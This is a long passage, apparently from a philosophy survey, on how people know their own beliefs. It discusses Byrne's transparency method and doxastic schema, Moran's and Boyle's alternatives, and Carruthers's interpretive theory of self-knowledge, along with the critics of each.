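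This explanation of privileged access doesn't cover how people know that they lack a belief. Anna doesn't know whether the number of stars is even, and if someone asks whether she *believes* that it is, she will say no. She can't have got this answer from the schema, because she had no premise to put into it. As Barnett notes, a defender of the schema could add another pattern, such as "It is unclear whether p, so I am uncertain whether p". But this pattern isn't self-verifying, because people can think a matter unclear and still have a firm opinion about it.

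Byrne also thinks his theory is economical. It requires only the ability to reason, which people need anyway, whereas Nichols and Stich have to add a monitoring mechanism. He points out that nobody seems to be self-blind, and that the obvious explanation is that self-knowledge takes nothing beyond rationality and other ordinary capacities. But Shoemaker can explain the same fact without any inference, so this fact doesn't favour Byrne's theory over his.

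### Finding a belief without changing it

Nishi Shah and David Velleman point out that if you want to know whether you already believe something, you shouldn't start investigating whether it is true. Barz describes two ways such an investigation could mislead you. Suppose Anna has never thought about a third world war. If she weighs the evidence when someone asks whether she believes there will be one, she may form a belief and then report it as if she had held it all along. Or suppose she has a superstition about the number thirteen. She may give it up when she weighs the evidence, and she will then overlook a belief she had a minute earlier.

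Shah and Velleman recommend asking yourself the question and noticing what you are spontaneously inclined to answer, without reasoning about it. Barz thinks this is still a form of the transparency method, because if the question is whether there will be a war, you are thinking about the war and not about yourself. The method should also detect beliefs you already have, since believing something involves being disposed to judge it true when the question comes up.

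Byrne can accept all this. He doesn't claim that Anna can find out what she believed before lunch by examining the evidence after lunch. She also doesn't have to examine any evidence to use the schema. In his own example, Byrne recalls that Obama was born in Hawaii and from that alone concludes that he believes it.

This answers the objection, but it means that the method is only as reliable as people's spontaneous answers. Suppose someone asks the employer who keeps marking down women's applications whether women are worse engineers than men. He immediately says that they aren't, and concludes that he believes they are equally good. If he believes the premise he reasoned from, he is right about that belief and has only missed another one that conflicts with it. But if his answer was a polite reflex, he never believed the premise, so he only appeared to use the schema and his conclusion may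 be false. The two cases might seem the same to him, so people can be wrong about whether they are using the schema, even though anyone who does use it reaches a true conclusion.

### Whether the step is an inference

Cassam doubts that inferring something from a premise requires believing the premise. He says logic teachers constantly infer things from premises they don't believe. A teacher might write on the board that all fish can sing and that Wanda is a fish, and infer that Wanda can sing, without coming to believe this conclusion. Barnett distinguishes inference in the strict sense, in which you take the premise to be a fact, from reasoning in which you only suppose it. Byrne needs only the claim that people who come to *believe* something by inference must believe what they infer it from. The logic lesson is not a counterexample to this claim.

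The difference between believing and supposing raises another problem for Byrne. Valaris, in *Transparency as Inference*, argues that a genuine rule of inference must also work when someone merely supposes the premise. Mary supposes that creationism is true. She infers that life appeared about six thousand years ago, which she knows to be false, and concludes that creationism isn't true. Fred supposes the same thing and uses the doxastic schema to infer that he believes in creationism. He knows that he doesn't, so he too concludes that creationism isn't true. Mary's argument is good, but Fred could use his to refute anything he doesn't already believe. He goes wrong when he uses the schema.

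Valaris thinks this requirement applies to inductive reasoning as well. Hikers who pack extra water because they might get lost are supposing that they will get lost and inferring what they would need. They can do this because the inference depends on the premise's content and works the same whether they believe the premise or only suppose it. The doxastic schema, however, works only if one believes the premise. Valaris concludes that when Anna comes to believe that she expects a war, the coming war isn't her ground for that belief.

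Byrne has compared his schema to the rule of necessitation in modal logic, the logic of possibility and necessity. This rule lets a logician infer "necessarily p" from "p", but only if she has proved p without assumptions, so it seems to be a legitimate rule that doesn't work under a supposition. Valaris answers that the systems that state the rule this way don't allow proofs from suppositions. Systems that do allow them require a stronger premise, such as "p is a theorem", and someone can suppose that premise and apply the rule. His answer seems right, and outside logic nobody should conclude that something is necessary just because it is true.

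The dispute is about more than the word "inference", because a transition from one belief to another isn't enough for inference. The monitoring mechanism also takes Anna from one belief to another, without any inference. If she doesn't treat the coming war as a reason for her conclusion, Byrne's theory begins to look like the theory he wanted to replace. Barnett describes a fallback position on which the mind reuses its reasoning mechanisms to produce self-ascriptions without inferring them. This might keep Byrne's theory economical, but he would have to give up the claim that people infer what they believe.

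### Whether the premise is a reason

Matthew Boyle, who wrote the other half of Byrne's joint paper, calls the inference from a fact to one's belief in it "mad". Anna can always ask herself what shows that she believes there will be a war. "There will be a war" doesn't answer this, because even if it is true, it doesn't tend to show that she believes it. Boyle thinks that a person who infers one thing from another must see some connection between them, and that otherwise she is only responding to a stimulus.

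Barz argues that Anna can't find the connection in the fact that the schema never leads anyone to a false conclusion. If she doesn't know that the schema is reliable, she is in the position of Sam the clairvoyant, whose beliefs are reliable for reasons he can't appreciate. If she does know it, she can use this knowledge only if she also knows that she is applying the schema. That requires knowing that she has judged that there will be a war, in which case she already knows what she believes.

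Barnett agrees with Boyle's verdict but not with his argument for it. He thinks defenders of the schema can easily resist the charge that the inference is mad, because they already deny that a reason has to be evidence. On reflection, they will accept "there will be a war" as a good reason for Anna to conclude that she believes there will be one.

Barnett asks what else they would have to accept. Suppose you see that a barometer reads "low" and infer that the air pressure is low. If the barometer is broken, you don't know this, even if you happen to be right. This could be because the reading is not a reliable sign of the pressure, or because inferring the pressure from the reading is not a reliable way to form beliefs. Normally it doesn't matter which explanation we choose, but it does for the schema. Future rain is a poor sign that Anna believes it will rain, unless she is an extraordinary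 forecaster, while inferring "I believe it will rain" from "it will rain" is completely reliable. So Byrne needs knowledge to depend on whether the inference is reliable, rather than on whether the fact it starts from is a reliable sign.

Barnett gives several arguments that it isn't, one of which develops the point about supposition. Frank Ramsey famously suggested that you can assert "if p, then q" if you would accept q on the supposition that p. So if the schema worked under suppositions, Anna could assert "If the number of stars is even, then I believe that it is even". She could assert the same about everything else, and would then be claiming to be omniscient. Byrne avoids this result by denying that the schema works under suppositions, though that makes it an unusual sort of reasoning.

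Degrees of confidence raise another difficulty. If rain is a good reason to think the tennis match will be cancelled, then someone who is fairly sure it will rain can be fairly sure the match will be cancelled. By the same principle, someone who is fairly sure it will rain, but not sure enough to believe it, should be fairly sure that she *believes* it will rain. But she can tell that she doesn't believe it. Byrne could say that the schema applies only once she has made up her mind. That would be consistent with his defence, but it suggests that her support comes from the fact that she believes it will rain, not from the rain.

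Barnett's argument about unexpected rain supports the same conclusion. Before Anna hears the forecast, she can't rule out that it will rain without her believing that it will. The forecast then convinces her that it will rain. If the fact that it will rain is her reason for thinking that she believes it, that fact must also be a reason to rule out rain that she doesn't expect. But unexpected rain is still rain, so the fact that it will rain can hardly be a reason to rule out unexpected rain. She can now rule it out because she expects rain.

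These arguments concern justification, but Barnett also makes an observation about psychology. Suppose that on Monday Anna believes it will rain on Tuesday, and infers that the match will be cancelled. If she later learns that Tuesday will be dry, she will stop believing that the match will be cancelled, but she will still believe that on Monday she expected rain. If she had inferred both beliefs from the premise that it would rain, we would expect her to reconsider both. This counts against Byrne's claim that people actually infer what they believe from facts about the world, and his defence depends on that claim.

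Valaris and Barz both say that Anna's ground is her own judgement. Valaris suggests that believing something involves a disposition to believe that one believes it. Judging that there will be a war triggers the disposition, and no inference is needed. This view is close to Shoemaker's.

Barz offers an argument that would justify Anna even if she never went through it. He assumes judging is a kind of silent assertion. When Anna judges that Toronto is in Ontario, she could reason that *that* was a sincere assertion that Toronto is in Ontario, that she made it, and that people believe what they sincerely assert. She doesn't have to listen inwardly to find out what she asserted, Barz says, because speakers understand their own words as they utter them. He also thinks she may presume that she is sincere unless something suggests otherwise, as she would with anyone else. This presumption seems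 too generous to the mother who keeps telling herself that her son is innocent. Barz's first premise is also about something Anna has done, so her evidence is about herself, even though she starts by thinking about Toronto.

### Making up one's mind

Richard Moran accepts the transparency method but holds that it gives people direct knowledge of their beliefs. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), he argues that it works because people can take a deliberative stance towards their own minds as well as a theoretical one. Anna would take the theoretical stance if she tried to discover what she believes, as a psychologist might. She takes the deliberative stance when she considers whether there will be a war and makes up her mind. On Moran's view, she then knows what she believes because she has settled it. He also argues that people who could know their beliefs only by investigation would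 be alienated from them.

Roessler's *Understanding Baseless Self-Knowledge* gives an example of how this alienation might sound. An expert on international affairs says that there will be a war. Asked how she knows that she believes this, she replies that her judgements usually express her beliefs, so her judgement is good evidence of what she believes. Boyle says that if he received this kind of report, he would ask to speak to the believer herself and not just to her biographer.

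Moran still has to explain why a conclusion about the war answers a question about Anna. He says she has a right to treat it as an answer if she can assume that the conclusion of her reflection determines what she believes. Cassam calls this the linking assumption, and argues that it makes her knowledge inferential after all. Anna is justified in taking her conclusion about the war to show what she believes only if she is justified in making the assumption. So the justification for her self-ascription comes partly from her justification for the assumption, which makes her knowledge epistemically inferential. Cassam suspects that it is psychologically inferential too. "Yes, there will be a war" is not yet an answer to "Do you believe that there will be a war?", and it is hard to see how Anna could get from one to the other except by inference.

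Moran could use Pryor's point to reply that Anna needs the linking assumption to ascribe the belief to herself, but that the assumption doesn't support the self-ascription. Cassam agrees that the assumption could have such a role, but says Moran hasn't shown that this is its only role.

The woman who has refused to fly for thirty years studies the accident statistics, concludes that flying is safe, and announces that she now believes it. Her family may reasonably doubt that the statistics have changed her mind, and if they are right to doubt it, she isn't justified in claiming to know what she believes. As with the lighting and the coloured wall, this doesn't prove that the linking assumption was among her reasons. But Moran says that the assumption gives people the *right* to answer one question by answering the other, which makes it a justifying belief rather than a mere background condition.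 So Cassam's argument succeeds against Moran's own explanation, though it wouldn't succeed against someone who held that the assumption only has to be true.

Byrne objects that Moran relies on too few examples. People sometimes learn what they believe by considering a question for the first time, but often they made up their minds long ago and don't need to deliberate, for example about where Obama was born.

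In an earlier paper, Boyle defended Moran by arguing that knowing your beliefs by making up your mind is the fundamental kind of self-knowledge, because anyone who can make assertions with understanding must be able to do it. Such a person asserts something when she thinks there are sufficient grounds for it. When she sincerely says "Obama will be re-elected", she expresses a belief, so she is entitled to add "I believe that Obama will be re-elected". Byrne replies that this shows only that what she adds would be true, a point his own defence of the schema had already made. The argument also applies equally well to opinions she formed years ago. If anything here is fundamental, it is the more general ability to say what one believes, whether or not one has just decided it. This seems right, and it means that Moran's account explains how people know their new beliefs but not their old ones.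 Moran and Gallois have since written commentaries on Byrne's book *Transparency and Self-Knowledge*, and Byrne answers their main objections in *Replies to Moran, Gallois, and Bar-On and Johnson* (2026).

### Reflecting on an awareness one already has

Boyle himself proposed in 2011 that to believe something is, in part, to know tacitly that one believes it. On this view, people neither infer their beliefs nor have to create them. When Anna goes from "There will be a war" to "I believe that there will be a war", she is only thinking consciously about something she already knew. Cassam finds this implausible, because people can have racist or sexist beliefs without realising it. Barz doubts that people have even a tacit awareness of the beliefs they form absent-mindedly, though he admits he has no argument for this. He also objects that Boyle's description of reflection, as shifting one's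 attention from the world to one's engagement with it, sounds like looking inward.

Boyle developed the idea in his book *Transparency and Reflection* (2024). Introducing a symposium on the book, he says that philosophers tend to treat self-knowledge as a special problem in epistemology, and that he wants to show it is more than that. He borrows Jean-Paul Sartre's distinction between "positional" consciousness, which is directed at an object such as a war or a cat, and the "nonpositional" consciousness of one's own state of mind that goes with it. In an example Roessler adapts from Sartre, you are absorbed in counting your cigarettes when somebody asks what you are doing. You can answer at once, although you hadn't been thinking about yourself. It is natural to say that you were already aware of what you were doing.

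Boyle thinks something similar is true of belief. When Anna believes there will be a war, she thinks about the war differently from how she would if she were only supposing or imagining it, because she treats the question as closed. According to Boyle, she is implicitly aware of this difference, and she doesn't need the concept of belief to be aware of it. Once she has the concept, she can reflect and say "I believe that there will be a war". This awareness justifies her statement, not the war itself. Boyle therefore avoids the problem about Fred, who only supposed that creationism was true and so had no awareness of believing it.

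Byrne (2025), in *Comment on Matt Boyle's Transparency and Reflection*, compares mental states to panes of glass through which people see the world. He thinks the glass is invisible, whereas Boyle thinks people are always faintly aware of it. Byrne doubts that Boyle has shown that this awareness exists. Some of his criticisms concern how people know their intentions. Byrne thinks they infer "I intend to go shopping" from "I will go shopping", except when their belief that they will go rests only on evidence. Boyle objects that this inference is reasonable only if "I will go" expresses a decision rather than a prediction, and that the person must already have some awareness of which it is.

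If you have decided to go shopping because you need new shoes, you will start planning which bus to catch. If you expect to go only because your wife will force you to at gunpoint, your thoughts will be quite different. Boyle takes the plans about the bus to show that you understand your thought that you will go shopping as expressing a decision. Byrne replies that they show only that the thought expresses a decision. A belief can affect your plans in a distinctive way without your being aware of the decision that produced it.

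The same reply works for belief. Anna will act differently if she believes there will be a war than if she merely supposes it, but it doesn't follow that she is aware of believing it. Boyle could answer that she can also keep her beliefs separate from her suppositions. But a small child who pretends a banana is a phone can also keep pretending separate from believing, and it isn't obvious that the child is aware of doing either.

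Even if Anna is implicitly aware of her belief, that awareness may not be enough for knowledge. Byrne points out that you can be aware of a pig writhing under a blanket without being in a position to know that it is a pig. Similarly, Anna might be aware of her belief without being in a position to know that it is a belief. And if the awareness already amounts to knowing that she has the belief, reflection is not needed to provide that knowledge.

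Boyle raises this problem himself and tries to solve it by considering inference. Someone who believes that the keys are in the kitchen or the car, and then learns that they aren't in the car, will infer that they are in the kitchen. She may never have thought about what follows from what. Boyle thinks she must still have some insight into the connection, or she would be reacting blindly and not inferring. He explains this insight by her potential to recognise the connection explicitly if she has the right concepts. Byrne grants for the sake of argument that inference requires this potential. But someone can have the potential to become aware of a connection without already having a hidden awareness of it.

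Roessler is much more sympathetic to Boyle but finds a similar difficulty. To know *that* you believe something, you need the concept of belief. Boyle says that implicit awareness doesn't require the concept, so it can't be knowledge of this kind. But then implicit awareness looks like a basis on which people come to know their beliefs, and Boyle aimed to explain self-knowledge without one. Boyle (2025) returns to pre-reflective awareness in *Replies to Corti, Haddock, Kitcher, Kraus, Musholt, and Roessler*.

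Roessler suggests dropping the claim that implicit awareness is independent of concepts. On this more modest view, Anna is implicitly aware of believing that there will be a war if she can say so straight away, without observing herself or using any other method of discovery. She can do this because anyone who can make judgements must be able to understand questions such as "Why do you believe that?". This avoids both the pig and the acorn, since Roessler doesn't claim that a further awareness underlies the ability. But an inferentialist will agree that Anna can answer straight away, and will say that she made an inference too quick to notice. Roessler has to show that she uses no method at all, not just that she answers quickly.

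## Inferring one's belief from evidence about oneself

On Byrne's account, Anna infers what she believes from a premise about the war, and she couldn't use that premise to find out what Ben believes. Ryle thought that people have no such special method for learning about themselves. In *The Concept of Mind* (1949), he wrote that "John Doe's ways of finding out about John Doe" are in principle the same as his ways of finding out about Richard Roe. In practice Doe has different information about the two of them, but Ryle denied that this always favours self-knowledge, since some things are easier to find out about other people.

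This can sound absurd, because although Anna might have to look back over her conduct to learn that she is vain, she doesn't have to watch herself to learn that she is thinking about the weather. Byrne, reviewing Carruthers's *The Opacity of Mind* for Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, thinks Ryle had an answer, since Ryle's evidence included "silent soliloquy", the words that run through a person's head. Anna can learn what she is thinking by noticing what she says to herself, much as she can learn what Ben is thinking by listening to him talk. Byrne calls it a slight exaggeration to say that her access to the two minds is the same in principle, because nobody else can hear her inner speech, but in both cases she has to infer a thought from words.

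The social psychologist Daryl Bem developed a similar idea, self-perception theory, in papers of 1967 and 1972. He proposed that people come to know their attitudes partly by inferring them from their behaviour and its circumstances. But they have to rely on such evidence, as an outside observer does, only to the extent that their internal cues are weak, ambiguous or uninterpretable. Suppose somebody asks Ben whether he likes the new neighbour. If the thought of her cheers him up, he can answer from that feeling. If he feels nothing in particular, he may remember that he has visited her three times this week and conclude that he must like her.

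The condition makes Bem's theory more plausible but leaves open how people know their attitudes when the cues are strong. Psychologists also use "attitude" more narrowly than philosophers do, as Carruthers warns in the preface to his book. They mean roughly a tendency to evaluate something, such as a political party or the death penalty. People believe that whales are mammals without having an attitude of this kind towards that fact. So even if Bem is right, we still need an account of how people know most of what they believe.

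### How Carruthers thinks it works

In *How we know our own minds*, Carruthers (2009) argued that people know their own attitudes by turning their mindreading capacities on themselves. Unlike Bem's theory, his interpretive sensory-access theory, set out at length in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), holds that a person has to interpret internal cues however strong they are. Carruthers calls a process interpretive if it draws on information about someone's circumstances, behaviour or recent mental life, the kind of information people use to work out what others think. An inner sense might also involve unconscious computation, but it wouldn't need this kind of information.

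According to Carruthers's essay for the National Humanities Center, the mindreading system has access only to what the senses and the imagination supply. When a person attends to a sight or a sound, the brain makes it available to many mental systems, including this one. If Anna is wondering about Ben, the system receives the look on his face, his boots and his grumbling. If she is wondering about herself, it receives her situation and what she sees and hears herself doing, along with her bodily sensations, feelings, mental images and inner speech. Carruthers groups images and inner speech with sensory input because the mechanisms for seeing and hearing also produce them. Anna hears an inner sentence as meaningful, for example as being about Napoleon, but the system never receives the belief that led her to form it.

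The system interprets this evidence using principles that people apply to everyone, such as that people know about what they see and choose what they prefer. To interpret speech, it works with the language system and uses grammar, intonation and context to quickly form a first interpretation of the attitude the words express. The result is a belief about an attitude, such as Anna's belief that Ben thinks it is raining, or that she thinks so herself.

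Suppose Ben asks Anna whether she believes that Napoleon was born in Corsica. Nichols and Stich would say that a mechanism copies her belief. Carruthers describes a different sequence. He does so in reply to Jordi Fernández, who had asked how he could know by interpretation that he believes there are no clowns on Jupiter, since he has never done anything that shows it. Anna first puts a question to her memory about Napoleon, not about herself. Her memory passes the answer to the system that produces speech. Because of how Ben worded his question, she says "I believe he was born in Corsica", either aloud or silently. She hears these words, and she comes to believe that she believes it only after her mindreading system interprets them as a sincere statement of what she believes.

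Anna therefore says what she believes before she has any belief about what she believes. Carruthers accepts this because he regards a report as an action, not a piece of knowledge. Anna may simply be telling Ben where Napoleon was born, which she can do without a belief about her own beliefs.

It is less clear how the sequence works for someone who has no opinion. Fernández points out that if Anna neither believes nor disbelieves that the number of stars is even, she won't affirm either answer in inner speech, so there seems to be nothing for her to interpret. Carruthers could reply that she says "no idea" to herself, or feels stumped, and that either would be evidence that she has no opinion. This reply is plausible as long as someone has asked her the question.

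Fernández also asks what would justify Anna in trusting her inner speech. She seems to need some reason to think that it generally matches her beliefs. But she could have checked this only if she had some other way of knowing them. Carruthers replies that nobody has checked Ben's words against his beliefs either. In both cases, he says, the interpretation counts as knowledge if the process that produced it is generally reliable. This reply won't satisfy an internalist, who thinks that reliability alone did not justify Sam's clairvoyant beliefs. But the internalist must then explain how anyone knows what other people believe. If her explanation doesn't require checking their words against their beliefs, Carruthers may be able to use it for self-knowledge too.

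### Why the interpretation goes unnoticed

If Anna is interpreting herself, it doesn't feel that way to her. In his National Humanities Center essay, Carruthers suggests this is because the mindreading system contains two simple rules: if someone thinks she is in a mental state, she is in it, and if she thinks she isn't, she isn't. He thinks the system uses these rules as shortcuts when people talk about their own minds. The rules leave no room for ignorance or error about oneself, so most people are baffled at first when asked how they know what they believe.

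The rules also explain why people rarely question how they have understood their own words. If Ben says something odd, Anna may wonder whether he is joking or lying, because she knows that people can disguise what they think. The system then prompts her to slow down and consider other interpretations. It doesn't do this for her own inner speech, because the rules imply that she has direct access to her own mind. So she accepts the first interpretation without noticing that she has interpreted anything.

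Carruthers has another reason to think that this first interpretation will usually be right. If you have been talking to a friend about money and she says she needs to go to the bank, you won't think of a river, because the conversation has made the financial meaning easier to bring to mind. Likewise, when you talk to yourself, the concepts that led you to form a sentence are still active as you hear it, so you are unlikely to misunderstand it.

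Dominic Murphy, who is broadly on Carruthers's side, doubts that people have such a strong intuition about self-knowledge, since they often ask one another "Is that what you really believe?" Carruthers thinks the question means "Or are you just saying that?" and so challenges the speaker's sincerity, not her self-knowledge. He also consulted experts on ancient Chinese and Indian philosophy and found no tradition sceptical about people's knowledge of their own minds.

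Byrne raises a different objection in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews: the two rules explain why people might think they can't be wrong about their own minds, but someone can give up that idea and still think that she doesn't interpret herself. Byrne also doubts that ordinary people have any view on the matter. If you told passengers on a bus that they know their thoughts by interpreting their inner speech, they would have no intuition for you to explain away. Byrne is probably right about this, but it doesn't hurt Carruthers's case much, because a defender of direct self-knowledge then can't appeal to ordinary people's intuitions.

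### What the theory leaves out

Ryle didn't say how people know that they have an itch or see a duck. Carruthers thinks that they know such things without interpretation. In reply to the philosopher Joëlle Proust, Carruthers (2011) limits his claim that self-knowledge depends on interpretation to "almost all" self-knowledge of propositional attitudes. He exempts people's knowledge of what they are seeing, hearing or picturing, and of some feelings of wanting or liking. Byrne remarks that a large part of the mind is therefore not opaque.

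Carruthers makes an exception for perception because of how mindreading works. To interpret someone's smile, the mindreading system must receive a visual representation of the smile. If it also has the concept of seeing, it can go straight from that representation to the judgement "I am seeing a person smiling". As Byrne points out, this is the transparency method applied to perception. Anna infers "I see a red tomato" from "There is a red tomato there". The inference raises the same worry about madness as the doxastic schema. It also raises a new one, since Anna may know about the tomato only by feeling it in her hand. Carruthers answers, roughly, that the visual information is recognisably visual. Byrne finds his remarks on this insightful but thinks he underestimates the difficulty.

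The exceptions listed in *Introspection, mindreading, and the transparency of belief* (Peters, 2018) also include judgements embedded in perception and attitudes stored within the mindreading system itself, which presumably would not need outside evidence about its own contents. The exception for perceptual judgements matters more, because it may cover the example that makes self-knowledge look easiest. When Anna looks out of the window and sees that it is raining, her judgement that it is raining is part of what she sees, so she may be able to know without interpretation that she has made it. But if she is in a room without windows an hour later and still believes that it is raining, she will have to interpret herself to know that she believes it.

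The theory covers such standing beliefs only indirectly. Carruthers says in the preface on the University of Maryland site that he concentrates on current thoughts because almost everyone agrees that people know their standing attitudes through current mental events. This overstates the agreement, since Nichols and Stich's mechanism copies a standing belief directly from the belief box. Carruthers also assumes that beliefs are discrete states in the brain and not just clusters of dispositions. His later chapter *On knowing your own beliefs* (2013) defends the theory against two constitutive alternatives, one of which treats beliefs as dispositions.

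### Why one might accept it

Carruthers argues that his theory explains the whole body of evidence better than its rivals, though he doesn't claim to prove it. Much of this evidence comes from experiments in which people seem to make the same mistakes about themselves as about others. He also argues that his theory is simpler, since nearly everyone agrees that people sometimes interpret themselves, and he sees no need for a second mechanism unless there is evidence for it. He adds that our ancestors lived in groups and had an obvious use for a capacity to understand one another, whereas it is harder to say why a separate mechanism for detecting one's own attitudes would have evolved.

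The theory also avoids a problem that Peters finds in the monitoring mechanism. Nichols and Stich think similar copying would explain how people know what they are supposing or doubting, so a mechanism that has copied "Napoleon was born in Corsica" must also register whether the original was in the belief box or the supposition box. Alvin Goldman suggests that it detects a pattern of neural activity distinctive of belief. Peters replies that Goldman hasn't explained how this pattern becomes linked to the judgement "I believe that". Carruthers doesn't need to explain this link, because on his theory people recognise a belief by what they hear themselves say.

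This evidence leaves open whether people sometimes know their attitudes directly. Peters thinks the experiments show at most that they often don't, so Carruthers's general claim depends on his being right about simplicity. Positing a second mechanism just to save a philosophical intuition would make the theory needlessly complicated, but the addition would be justified if people couldn't judge their own attitudes as accurately as they do without it.

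### Katherine and the outgrown clothes

The philosopher Krista Lawlor describes a woman called Katherine who wonders whether she wants another child. While putting away the clothes her son has outgrown, she lingers over the memory of holding a newborn. When an acquaintance says she is pregnant, Katherine feels something that could be envy. She says "I want another child", and perhaps saying it gives her a sense of ease. Lawlor calls such experiences "internal promptings". If the sense of ease lasts, Katherine can conclude that she does want another child.

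Cassam uses the case to argue that self-knowledge can be inferential in both senses. Katherine consciously infers what she wants from her promptings, so her knowledge is psychologically inferential. He thinks it is also epistemically inferential because, although a pang of envy isn't itself a belief, she has to be justified in believing that the pang is envy. If it might just as well be irritation with her acquaintance, it is no evidence about whether she wants a child. Moran would worry that someone who has to infer her own desire is alienated from it. Cassam sees no connection between inference and alienation, since Katherine may wholeheartedly identify with the desire once she has discovered it.

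Katherine's sense of ease is more ambiguous than Cassam allows. She may feel settled because she has found out what she wanted all along, or because she has stopped wondering and made up her mind. In the second case, her words helped to create the desire, as the councillor's answer created his opinion about the bypass. But the memory and the envy, which came before she said anything, are evidence that she already wanted another child.

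But Katherine's question is about a desire, and beliefs don't usually come with yearnings. Anna believes that Napoleon was born in Corsica without feeling anything about it. Cassam doesn't claim that beliefs are like desires in this way. For ordinary beliefs he relies on his argument that the transparency method is inferential, so Katherine's case doesn't support his view about them.

The case carries over better to beliefs that people have trouble admitting to. Suppose Katherine wonders whether she believes her marriage will last. She pictures herself at sixty and notices that she is living alone. She feels a jolt when her husband mentions a house they might retire to, and when she tells herself that of course the marriage will last, the words sound hollow. She could reasonably infer from this that she doesn't believe it will. But she can also think about the marriage itself, and if she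 concludes that it is sound, she has at least some reason to say she believes it will last. By contrast, thinking about whether another child would be a good idea may tell her very little about whether she wants one. So for belief, internal promptings matter most when someone has reason to doubt that her considered answer is what she really thinks.

### Whether the transparency method needs interpretation

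Carruthers accepts the transparency method for seeing but not for believing. In a passage that Byrne quotes in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Carruthers asks how someone could use the doxastic schema to find out that she believes whales are mammals. She asks herself whether whales are mammals, and her mind produces an answer. If the answer is a sentence in inner speech, Carruthers thinks the theory becomes the view that people know their beliefs by expressing them. If the answer is a silent judgement, without words or images, whatever applies the schema needs the information that this judgement is occurring, and Carruthers thinks an inner sense would have to supply it.

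Byrne replies that we don't need an inner sense to detect a belief before we can reason from it. If you hear a kettle whistling and infer that the water is boiling, you have to believe that the kettle is whistling, but you don't have to know that you believe it. Similarly, someone can reason from the premise that whales are mammals without first detecting that she believes it, even when her conclusion is about herself. Peters adds that infants who can't yet think about beliefs can still make simple inferences, which they couldn't do if reasoning required people to identify their own attitudes first.

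This seems to defeat Carruthers's argument that the schema requires an inner sense. But the inference about the kettle still works if you only suppose that the kettle is whistling, whereas the schema, as Valaris's example of Fred showed, doesn't work under a supposition. So someone using the schema has to respond differently to beliefs and suppositions, which ordinary reasoning doesn't require. They could do this without being aware of the difference, just as people act on what they believe and not on what they merely suppose. But then the schema's success depends on a causal connection to belief as well as on the ordinary ability to reason.

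### Using one's own beliefs to interpret others

Ori Friedman and Adam Petrashek argue that Carruthers's own account of mindreading gives people direct access to their beliefs. Suppose Louise is an expert on British history, and you conclude that she knows the Battle of Hastings took place in 1066. You infer this partly from the principle that experts know a lot about their subject, and partly from your own belief about the date, so your mindreading system must have access to that belief. Friedman and Petrashek ask why, if the system can attribute the belief to Louise, it couldn't simply attribute it to you.

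Byrne thinks that this argument confuses two kinds of access. The system might have access to *what* you believe (that the battle took place in 1066) or to the *fact that* you believe it. It needs only the date to work out what Louise knows. Other mental systems can use the date too, for example when you calculate how long ago the battle was, and nobody would say you need to know your own beliefs to do the subtraction.

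The distinction is sound, and it shows that Friedman and Petrashek's conclusion doesn't follow. But it helps Carruthers less than it seems to. The doxastic schema requires only one premise, the proposition you believe. If Byrne is right about the schema, and your mindreading system has the information that the battle took place in 1066, the system could infer "I believe that the battle took place in 1066" in one step, without consulting your inner speech. Carruthers already allows it to do something similar when it goes from a visual representation of a smile to "I am seeing a person smiling". To rule out this route to knowing our beliefs, he needs to show that the schema fails or that the system doesn't use it.

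### Whether the evidence is sufficient

Georges Rey, who shares Carruthers's doubts about infallible self-knowledge, thinks that people need more evidence to know their own states of mind than the interpretive theory allows them. In their exchange for the National Humanities Center, he describes lying awake at night and suddenly picturing an argument with a neighbour. He might resent what she said, feel guilty or ashamed about what he said, or just be annoyed with the city for not marking their property line. The image fits all of these, but he has no doubt which is true. Rey concludes that he must have further information. He suggests that the brain attaches tags to its representations, much as a computer adds ".doc" or ".jpg" to a file name, and that people can detect these tags in their own case.

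Carruthers compares the sleepless man to someone listening to a friend on the telephone, who can't see her face or surroundings but can hear that she is worried, doubtful or hopeful. The sleepless man can hear his own inner speech in the same way, and he has his feelings and images as well. Rey answers that people usually speak to their friends for a reason, and that we understand them by working out what that reason is. Images that drift through a sleepless mind usually have no purpose, so the principles we use to interpret other people don't help.

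Rey's answer is good for drifting images but less convincing for belief. If someone asks Anna whether whales are mammals and she says to herself "Yes, they are", the purpose of her words is to answer the question. The problem is harder if the sentence "whales are mammals" comes into her head unprompted. She might be expressing a belief, rehearsing a line from a children's book or trying out a supposition, and the words would be the same. Carruthers can appeal to what she was doing and thinking just beforehand, though much of that would need interpreting too.

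In *Beliefs in an Opaque Brain*, Abugattas Escalante (2016) takes the objection further, arguing that, on Carruthers's assumptions, the perceptual evidence for any of a person's beliefs about her own beliefs always leaves far too many other possibilities open. He thinks cognitive scientists would face a similar problem if they tried to identify the attitude that really caused someone's behaviour. He traces both problems to the theory's conflation of two uses of words such as "belief".

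Underdetermination doesn't refute the theory by itself, because the evidence about other people never settles what they think either. Ben could be grumbling about the rain to get out of walking the dog, but Anna can still know that he believes it is raining. To refute the theory, critics would need to show that people know their own attitudes more reliably than interpretation would allow. Rey thinks they obviously do, since people later remember what they were thinking and act accordingly, as when someone gets up to pay a bill he suddenly felt guilty about. Carruthers replies that people forget most of their passing thoughts, so a few successes of this kind show very little. Rey admits that he knows of no studies of how reliable people are. Without such studies, the objection shows only that Carruthers must explain how people interpret themselves so well, if they do.

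### A direct method learned from others

Uwe Peters agrees with Carruthers that people begin by using what they have learned about other minds, but he thinks they end up with a method that is not inferential. Children learn that they can find out whether someone believes something by asking her whether it is so. Peters suggests that they then try this on themselves, so that a child who wonders whether she believes the shop is shut will ask herself whether it is shut.

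She still has to get from "The shop is shut" to "I believe that the shop is shut". Peters explains this step with a well-known test of whether children understand false belief. Sally puts a marble in a box and leaves the room, and Anne moves it to another box. A child who understands what belief is will predict that Sally will look in the first box, because people act on what they believe and not directly on how things are. If someone asks the child to fetch the marble herself, she goes to the second box. If anyone asks why, she says "Because the marble is in there", since she takes herself to be acting on the facts.

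The child now has a problem, because she thinks that people act on their beliefs but that she acts on how things are. She could decide that she is an exception, but sometimes she will look for the marble in the wrong place, and other people will tell her that she only *thought* it was there. Peters thinks she will eventually resolve the conflict by reinterpreting what she took to be the facts as the facts *as she sees them*, that is, her beliefs. She can then use the rule "If p is the case, then I believe p".

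Taken literally, this rule implies that she is omniscient. Peters denies this, because the child still distinguishes between how things are from her point of view and how they are independently of anyone's. The rule applies only to the former. But then it amounts to "If p is the case from my point of view, then I believe p", and it isn't clear how she could apply this without already knowing how things are from her point of view. Peters could answer that the child learned to make the connection by resolving the conflict, and doesn't have to think about her point of view again each time.

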